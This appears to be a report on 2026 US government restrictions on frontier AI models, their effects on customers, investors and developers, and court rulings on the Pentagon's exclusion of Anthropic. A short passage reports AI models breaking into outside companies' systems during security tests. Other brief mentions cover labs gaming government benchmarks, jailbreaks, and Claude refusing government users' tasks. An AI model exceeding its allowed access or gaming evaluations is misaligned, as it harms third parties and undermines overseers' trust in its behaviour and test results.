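| Instrument | Licence letter from the Commerce Department under export-control law | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first; from 26 June, more than 100 approved organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Length | 18 days for Fable 5; 14 days before approved organisations regained Mythos 5 | 13 days |
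| Conditions | A new classifier, early access for government testers, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks | CAISI testing, official feedback on the customer list, changes made during the talks |
| Freedom to refuse | None without breaking the law | Complete on paper, doubtful in practice |

The two restrictions lasted about as long as each other, but a fortnight's restriction does far more damage when customers already depend on the product. Companies that had built Fable into their software lost it within hours, whereas nobody outside OpenAI's circle of testers had built anything on GPT-5.6. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official's account of a call on the night of 12 June, in which Amodei told Lutnick that the letter would force the models offline and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

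Only the last row is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If that is accurate, the request carried an implied threat, though the source did not describe a penalty.

### Why OpenAI fared better

The month of briefings, the usual explanation for OpenAI's easier treatment, cannot fully account for it because Anthropic had briefed officials too. OpenAI went further in letting officials decide who could use the product. It also addressed their doubts before the product had any customers to lose, so waiting did the company little harm.

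The order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI readier to accept limits on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had not expected the limits and openly disliked them, but it agreed to them two weeks after Commerce showed that it could take a model off the market overnight. Axios wrote in its newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) that AI companies had to keep the government happy with Fable "fresh in everyone's minds". Kessler described this precedent effect to Congress. The case for it is fairly good, though it rests on timing and the judgment of outsiders. Altman has given a different reason, that the staged release was the quickest way to reach everyone.

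OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of a similar letter can explain only how much OpenAI later conceded, not why it began cooperating.

Several other things may have helped OpenAI:

- Nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and with only 20 customers there were few people in a position to find one.
- Officials had no quarrel with OpenAI like the one over the South Korean telecoms company that had access to Mythos.
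- Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5, so the government had less to fear from it.
- By late June CAISI and the NSA had spent two weeks examining Anthropic's safeguards, and OpenAI may have benefited from what they had learned.

The role of politics is harder to judge. OpenAI had signed the Pentagon agreement that Anthropic refused, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. Good relations surely made the talks easier, but OpenAI still faced the limits, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic. Axios also concluded at the time that Anthropic was no longer being singled out.

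OpenAI's preview also resembled Project Glasswing, the staged release that Anthropic had voluntarily adopted in April at the expense of sales. By June the government expected the same of OpenAI. OpenAI might otherwise have profited from Anthropic's caution, but it now had to stage its own releases too, at least for models of that strength.

### Trump's technology allies disagree

The request to OpenAI upset people who had supported the administration's approach to AI. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, wrote that Trump had been right to choose a pro-innovation strategy and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". The two positions are compatible, because Sacks had justified the Anthropic order by a specific jailbreak that the company would not fix, and nobody had reported such a flaw in GPT-5.6.

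Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that competition between labs, as they overtake one another, had helped drive progress. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* also quotes the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, who called the limits "hugely bearish" for investors because a lab whose best product may have to wait for officials is worth less. They all worry that the limits would slow American labs but not Chinese ones.

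Others wanted the government involved but on clearer terms. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, thought the government's role was "super important" if it could balance safety against access. The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos pointed out that clear rules would bring their own problem, since labs could train their models to do well on whatever benchmark the government published. That is the best argument for classifying the tests, as the executive order does, but it is a poor reason to hide the rest of the process.

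### An unwritten licence?

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Fortune that the government was turning old legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Both object that officials without published criteria can favour one company over another, and that the company that loses out has nobody to appeal to.

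When Axios reported on 8 July that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is legally correct for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without committing an offence.

Altman's memo, however, describes officials approving each customer. A seller in that position needs their agreement to make a sale, which is most of what a licence does. An ordinary licensing system would also have given OpenAI written criteria and a right to challenge a refusal. The critics are therefore right about how the preview worked, although the White House is right that nobody imposed it. OpenAI did not refuse the limits, so how Washington would have responded if it had is unknown.

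The administration's improvised process was quick. OpenAI waited thirteen days, whereas a statute would have taken Congress months at best, and its members have failed for years to agree on one. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, thought that talks like these were now "the right thing for the companies and for the government", but that "we should never have been here", since other countries had spent those years writing rules. Axios' source on the Anthropic dispute also believed that an agreed scale for jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls.

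Testing speed depends on having enough testers. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that the government had failed to recruit technical experts and had sidelined CAISI. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million a year. If three labs finished models in the same month, the order in which CAISI tested them could decide which lab launched first.

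### Grok, Gemini and Meta's Muse

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, released Grok 4.5 to the public on 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 became generally available. Press reports mention no government limit on Grok 4.5. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks in the company's own chart, but it trailed the largest new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios. Its lower capability is enough to explain why the government would limit GPT-5.6 but not Grok 4.5, without any favour to Musk, because Opus 4.8 had also stayed on sale throughout June. Quartz reported that Grok 4.5 also had safeguards meant to block malicious users but allow legitimate security research.

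Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nobody has described a request or threat behind this, so Google seems to have adopted the new routine before anyone forced it to. The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June launch date for a different reason. Google was trying to fix the model's weak coding, according to a Bloomberg report cited by eWeek.

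No government limit on a Meta model is publicly known. In early August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a security test, after an outside contractor's mistake gave it internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In June the government had responded to a report that Fable might help attackers by imposing a worldwide licence requirement within a day, but no licence letter has been reported over any of these break-ins. One reason may be that the executive order concerns releases, and the break-ins happened during testing.

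OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is the better comparison for GPT-5.6. Launched on 3 September, it was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests, started with organisations in its Daybreak programme and promised wider access "in the coming days", according to Axios. It kept the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI itself appears to have chosen these stages, which suggests that staged release had become its normal practice for its most capable models, although the risk would have justified it even without a precedent.

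### A testing framework kept from the public

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the deadline but decided not to publish it. Officials presented it on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported that attendees could not photograph the document, so they have had to work from memory. The executive order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government was not "going to broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

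People who attended, or heard from those who did, have described the main terms:

- It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release.
- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch.
- During the review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it.
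- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model under review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to include the developer's own staff. If so, the review could hinder a lab's own work as well as delay the launch, because labs use their unreleased models internally.

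Companies that make open-weight models avoid the wait because their models are excluded, which helps those trying to catch up. But some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", a status these companies have no way to earn. Some firms outside the discussions may never volunteer because they do not know what they would be volunteering for, people in the industry told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

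Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to copy a developer's compliance. After Italy's order in 2023, any developer could read what the Garante wanted from OpenAI, but in August 2026 a small American lab could not find out which terms OpenAI and Anthropic had been following. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would give oversight to a civilian agency.

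The framework's voluntary design also leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, a weakness that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified before the framework existed. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". By 9 September it still had no process for reporting incidents to the public. It also had no settled definition of a covered model, and one source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

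## What customers and investors did

By the time officials presented their testing framework in August 2026, Anthropic had faced two government actions and its customers had had months to react. Analysts tracked those customers through app downloads, company payments and public code. Most of their figures measure whether people kept using Claude, and very few measure where those who stopped went instead, which is what a rival would want to know.

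### Consumers turned against ChatGPT

Consumers reacted first, and their reaction hurt OpenAI, which had announced its contract with the Pentagon late on Friday 27 February. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites figures from the app-data firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. On Monday 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

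These percentages start from small numbers. Lee gave no counts, but ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2% below their level of the previous week, and worldwide they rose 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's daily users in the United States grew by 12%, 5% and 8% on three successive days, or about 27% in all. If the 60-to-1 ratio held there too, that gain equalled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's audience. (One of the more alarming figures, a 17% fall in visits to ChatGPT's website, compares a Sunday with the Monday before it.)

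The wave lasted at least four days. Uninstalls were still rising on 3 March, when Lee's figures stop, and averaged three times the previous month's level over the four days. Claude held first place in Apple's US chart throughout. These figures don't show whether the people who deleted ChatGPT stayed away, since they could reinstall the app or keep using the website. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (Financial Times, August 2026) described OpenAI as slipping back for much of the year until a new model revived it in July. But that judgement rests largely on revenue, and OpenAI had been losing ground to Claude among programmers well before the Pentagon dispute.

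The link between ChatGPT deletions and the Pentagon news is about as firm as this kind of evidence gets, because one-star reviews of the app rose 775% on the same Saturday. It is harder to tell which news people were reacting to, since Trump's order against Anthropic and OpenAI's agreement came within hours of each other, but users who deleted ChatGPT were presumably angry about the agreement. A few of them may have switched to Google's Gemini, whose downloads grew 9% compared with a usual 2%, as Google was not involved.

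Anthropic also depends less on consumers for its income than OpenAI does. Claude's in-app revenue rose 28% and then 25% on the two days, but subscriptions of every kind had brought in only about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so the response of businesses mattered more.

### Business customers, month by month

The best public record of business customers comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. Its AI Index draws on more than 85,000 American firms and counts a firm as an Anthropic customer in any month it paid Anthropic anything (Ramp, 2026).

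| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | Hegseth demands "any lawful use" terms |
| February | 24.4% | 34.4% to 35.4% | New Claude models on the 5th and 17th; Pentagon exclusion on the 27th |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Formal designation of Anthropic |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Claude outages and usage limits |
| *New method from here* | | | |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | |
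| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off on the 12th |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | Fable 5 back on the 1st; GPT-5.6 open to all on the 9th |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | Price cuts by both companies |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | GPT-6 Astra launched on the 3rd |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

(Ramp's letters give two different figures for OpenAI in February. One implies a fall of 1.5 points from January, the next an 11-point lead over Anthropic.)

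Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April, a month later than in Okta's sign-on records. An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the measure in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, saying, "These are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card." The objection was partly mistaken, because Ramp counts invoices as well as cards, but a revision a month later gave it some support. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a method meant to catch more large-company spending, which raised OpenAI by about seven points and Anthropic by about four. The monthly changes in that letter imply revised April figures of 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic, and the new method put the overtaking in May.

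The index also has gaps in what it measures. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from when the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis began to republish the series, warns that it misses free tools such as Gemini, AI features built into other software, and how heavily a firm uses what it buys. Ramp acknowledges that the index also misses employees who do their work through personal accounts. Ramp divides firms by industry, size and source of funding, but not by whether they work for the Pentagon, so defence contractors, which had the strongest reason to drop Claude in March, cannot be separated from other firms.

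### How much of the rise came from the dispute

The timing suggests that the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic does not explain much of the 14.9-point rise in Anthropic's share of firms between January and April. The exclusion came on 27 February, after nearly all of that month's record 4.9-point gain. Most of OpenAI's fall in February, the largest in a single month for any AI company Ramp tracked, also came before the exclusion, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon was one day old when the month ended. OpenAI's share was roughly level in March, the first full month after the backlash.

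Anthropic gained 10 points in March and April, but how many of those it would have gained anyway depends on which earlier trend is projected forward. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) recorded gains of 2.1 points in October 2025 and 0.8 in November. Anthropic gained another 1.6 points in December and 2.8 in January.

| Monthly gain assumed without the exclusion | Expected gain, March and April | Left to explain |
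|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points, the October to January average | 3.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 2.8 points, as in January | 5.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 4.9 points, as in February | 9.8 points | 0.2 points |

The exclusion could account for anywhere from none to about two-fifths of the January-to-April rise. The low end looks more likely because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, and new models usually bring a jump in use within weeks. The gains also started among early adopters. In March, 66% of companies backed by venture capital paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI, while OpenAI still led in most industries. Software firms were ahead of the rest, as one would expect with a popular coding tool.

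Ara Kharazian, the Ramp economist who writes the letters, gave the dispute more weight. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* he noted that Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time AI buyers that chose between it and OpenAI, a reversal of 2025. Performance and price did not seem to explain this, since OpenAI's coding tool Codex was comparable and cheaper. He suggested, as a guess, that Anthropic had become "cool", and mentioned that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had taken up Claude after the backlash over OpenAI's agreement. Two famous users are weak evidence about corporate purchasing. The 70% figure is better evidence, because first-time buyers aren't held back by existing habits or contracts, but it also comes from February.

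A month later, Kharazian tried to explain why the government's action had done so little damage. In Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), he wrote that businesses had "shrugged it off" and that this weakened the credibility of the government's threat. That slightly overstates the case, because a judge had by then temporarily blocked the designation, so firms were ignoring a threat that was partly suspended. Anthropic was also short of computing power and was turning business away, so it could have lost nervous customers without its totals showing it.

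Businesses mostly added Anthropic as a second supplier, so most of its growth did not come at OpenAI's expense. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that 79% of Anthropic's business customers in January also paid OpenAI, and that both companies lost about 4% of their customers a month. About 41% of the firms that paid either company in January paid both, and the share was 52% by May, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Some firms did replace a vendor. The same letter reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, but it does not specify which vendor or when.

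### June, when two models disappeared

The Commerce order had little visible effect on the index. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) shows Anthropic up 2.5 points in May, 1.4 in June and 1.1 in July, while OpenAI stayed level. Use of platforms that host open-weight models rose slightly, but 93% of the firms using them also paid Anthropic.

Customer counts are limited evidence of how much business moved between the companies. A firm that already used both Anthropic and OpenAI in May, lost Fable 5 on 12 June, and then sent half its work to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while keeping the rest on Claude Opus 4.8 would still count as a customer of both. Spending shares would be a better guide, but they change so much even without government action that a shift in June would be hard to interpret. Between late September and late October, Anthropic's share of token spending in a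 smaller Ramp sample rose from 51% to 61%, while OpenAI's fell from 44% to 35%.

The Financial Times article gives the most direct account of what the order cost Anthropic. It reports that revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the limits on Fable, and has since rebounded. The article doesn't say how much revenue was lost, but the amount at risk can be estimated. Anthropic was earning about $47 billion a year in late spring, or roughly $2.3 billion every eighteen days. If Fable had brought in the 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models that Ramp measured in July, the order put about $260 million at risk. The estimate would be lower after accounting for customers who fell back to an older Claude model, and higher after accounting for launch-week enthusiasm, since developers used Fable far more in its first three days than they did in July.

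### Developers who lost Fable 5

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard followed some of those developers through the shutdown. Hua used GitHub, where a programmer proposes a change to a project as a "pull request" and someone then merges or rejects it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it.

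Hua found 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days it was on sale. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and never named Fable. The measure of productivity was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua estimated

$$M_{jd} = u_j + v_d + b_1 B_{jd} + b_2 S_{jd} + b_3 R_{jd} + e_{jd}$$

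where $M_{jd}$ is 1 if a pull request that developer j opened on day d was merged in time and 0 if it was not. The term $u_j$ absorbs each developer's usual success rate, $v_d$ whatever affected everybody that day, and $e_{jd}$ the remaining chance variation. B, S and R mark the Fable users' pull requests before the launch, during the three days on sale and after the model's return, so the shutdown is the baseline. The average of $b_2$ and $b_3$ is the effect of having Fable, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved in step.

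| Period | Claude-labelled pull requests that named Fable 5 | Share of all the group's pull requests with a Claude label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | None | About 6.7% |
| On sale, 9 to 12 June | 82.3% | 16.5% |
| Switched off, 15 to 30 June | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Back on sale, 2 to 15 July | 26.9% | 8.1% |

During the shutdown, 74.6% of the labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable available than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher). Adjusting for developers using Fable for only some of their work raises the estimate to 2.7 points, which is still not significant. One of the alternative calculations Hua tried gave a significant gain, of 3.6 points. The developers did not slow down during the shutdown,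 each opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards.

Getting a pull request merged is an easy test to pass. About 92% of this group's pull requests were being merged before Fable existed, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample that Hua examined more closely, the authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. A better model might save time or solve harder problems without changing the merge rate. But Hua found much the same result for five other Claude upgrades during 2026, where the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers seem to give these tools work that the older model could already do.

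The study can't show that Fable's users stayed with Anthropic, though it has been read that way. Hua collected the data by searching for Claude's label, so the 74.6% is a share of the work that was still labelled as Claude's. It leaves out any developer who spent the shutdown using Codex. Of the 253 Fable users who opened any pull request in those weeks, only 84 opened one with a Claude label. For the rest, nobody can tell which tool, if any, wrote the code.

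The last column of the table is the closest measure of departures. The Claude-labelled share of the group's work fell from 16.5% to 6.7% when Fable became unavailable, which returned it to its level before the launch. Developers may therefore have gone back to their old habits after trying Fable for three days, rather than left Claude. If so, Anthropic lost little beyond the extra work Fable had attracted. This fits the earlier finding from OpenRouter that the closest substitute for one Claude model is usually another. But the label is too patchy to settle the question, because only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code name the model in their description.

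Fable's 26.9% share of labelled pull requests in July understates its return. A third of those pull requests named no model, most of them from one developer with a custom label, and leaving them out brings Fable's share to about 41%. Anthropic's decisions may also have weakened the return. It capped subscribers' use of Fable until 7 July and had released a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

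Business use of Fable was also low. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Kharazian reported that Fable made up 6% of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic in its first month back, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. He blamed Fable's price, about twice Sol's. In the July breakdown that Willison (2026) reproduced, firms spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable. The shutdown may also have reduced demand, since Fable lost its launch weeks and faced GPT-5.6 soon after its return. Price probably mattered more, because Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5, launched in late July, overtook Fable in business spending within weeks.

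### The billions Anthropic expected to lose

Anthropic had told a court to expect far worse. In March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the Pentagon's action could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and that the harm would be "almost impossible to reverse" if the measures stood. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists his estimates, including hundreds of millions of dollars at risk on Defense Department work alone. Metz's *Anthropic tells judge it could lose billions If US shuns AI tool* reports that a day after the company sued, its lawyer, Michael Mongan, cited losses on the same scale when he asked Judge Rita Lin for a quick ruling.

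Anthropic's revenue, however, rose to $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) grew from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion in late spring, Particle News reported. By July it was above $65 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, which cautions that Anthropic appears to count some sales through cloud partners in full, where its peers count only their own share.

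This doesn't make Rao's forecast dishonest or clearly wrong, because he was estimating a loss against what Anthropic would otherwise have earned, which nobody can observe. His estimate also depended on customers taking what he called a "maximal reading" of the ban, as worded in Hegseth's post. The formal letters were much narrower, the judge then stepped in, and the scenario Rao described never occurred. He also had a reason to describe it vividly, because a company seeking an urgent court order has to show that waiting would hurt it.

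Anthropic more than tripled its annualised sales during three months in which the government was calling it a security risk, so the expectation that customers would be quick to leave seems wrong in hindsight. If the ban cost the company billions, the loss is hard to see because its growth was among the fastest ever for a company of its size.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale named both the Pentagon designation and the Commerce order, and warned that similar actions could follow. In discussing the designation, it said the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, an article from Reuters. Companies list a wide range of risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*,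 found Dario Amodei's reputation on the list as well. But Reuters noted that Anthropic's warning differed from those of other firms. SpaceX also warned about its relations with the government, but it was worried about losing government business, while Anthropic, which sells little to the government, was worried that officials' opinion of it would spread to its commercial customers.

### Investors

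Anthropic had no listed shares at the time of the Commerce order, but investors could trade a contract on one platform that tracked the company's expected value. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reported that the contract fell 3.7% on the news. Traders had only about $8.6 million in it, so a few of them could have moved the price. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune that "heck yeah there's regulatory risk".

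FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gave a more considered estimate. The order barely changed its central forecast of an IPO near the end of the year at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, but it made very bad outcomes more likely. After Commerce lifted the order, FutureSearch judged that most of the damage was gone. This approach is sensible because the eighteen days the order lasted matter less than the chance of another, longer one.

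Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's middle estimate. Before the sale, the Reuters article in Mint had reported that it could value the company at $2 trillion, about twice the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in late spring. The prospectus described both government actions, and investors still bought the shares. The sale doesn't show whether they thought the risk was small or thought it was large but worth taking at that price.

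There is much less evidence about investors in the rivals. OpenAI had no listed shares in February or June. Google, Amazon and Meta earn most of their money elsewhere, so a study like the one Bertomeu and colleagues made of Italian companies would have little to measure. Google and Amazon would also be odd test cases because they own part of Anthropic. Amazon, whose warning led to the Commerce order, recorded a gain of a billion dollars or more on its Anthropic stake in the quarter that contained the order, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The gain probably came from the new funding round.

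OpenAI's revenue is a rough substitute for a share price. The Financial Times put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August, up 35% since the start of July. People with knowledge of the matter attributed the growth to GPT-5.6, which went on general sale after Fable had come back. If OpenAI had gained many of the customers who lost access to Fable, the growth should have begun in June.

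The one clear market reaction to a rival's standing with the government came in November, when traders marked down SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, after the Democrats' election victories. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, attributed this to Elon Musk's relationship with the Trump administration. Some investors had evidently valued the company partly for that relationship and expected it to be worth less under the Democrats. Kharazian thought they had overreacted. The share of Ramp's firms paying for SpaceX's AI had risen by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%, the fastest growth of any developer in the index that month.

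## The courts on excluding one supplier, August to November 2026

Most businesses kept buying Claude after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but they could not be sure that the designation was lawful. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one statute, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the one made under another. The surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of defence work, and the reasoning behind it could apply to any developer that sells to the military.

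### One dispute, two statutes

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Defense Secretary Hegseth's letters of 3 March invoked two statutes. Under the 2018 procurement-security law that contains 41 U.S.C. § 4713, an excluded company has 60 days from receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*), and no other court can hear the case. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in an ordinary trial court in California. Judges had little precedent. In the spring, Lawfare counted only one publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

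On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her while she considered the case, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic's growth that spring and summer therefore came while one of the two designations was fully in force.

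| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | The same first two, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Was notice needed beforehand? | Yes | No, because the need was urgent |
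| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) starts from the word "adversary". In 2010, when Congress passed the law that became section 3252, it feared that hostile suppliers would plant malicious code in military systems. Lin read it as a law about covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued over its contract openly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had written in a four-page memo that restrictive terms gave the company an "operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin found that contract terms had nothing to do with the sabotage Congress had in mind.

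The Pentagon had also changed its account of the danger. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By the summer the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The worry about hidden flaws is reasonable, since nobody can fully inspect how these models work, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides when to install it. Lin concluded that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism set it apart from other vendors.

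She found procedural faults too. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for them. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures anyway. Michael's memo made the motive fairly easy to show, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms silently. Lin disagreed, because Claude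 had had similar limits for two years while officials praised it and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public.

Lin also treated the precedent effect as part of the legal problem. Courts give the government more leeway over speech when it acts as an employer or a buyer. A buyer can end a contract without deterring other companies. Lin held that the leeway did not apply, because making a public example of a company works by deterring others, presumably "other AI companies and defense contractors".

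The case produced a rare documented example of business moving from Anthropic to a rival. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched its work for the Food and Drug Administration from Claude to a competing model, which the ruling does not name. The FDA is a civilian agency, so the loss came from the wider campaign against Anthropic, not from the rules on military systems.

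Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor, and she did not order it to buy Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity between military suppliers and Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the Washington opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Section 4713 lists sabotage, the malicious addition of unwanted functions and the extraction of data, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the whole list implied bad intent. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only to arrange, operate or control, which covers training a model to refuse certain tasks. On this reading, the law depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands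 the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive under section 3252, but said section 4713 did not require one.

According to MeriTalk, the majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused tasks from government users and on a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when commanders needed it, because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training.

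That premise is hard to reconcile with the California record, where the government did not dispute that the usage policy on Pentagon work was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Training affects which requests a model refuses, but that is not the same as enforcing a clause about surveillance. The refusals were also less alarming than they sound. The government's California briefs relied on a 2025 episode in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

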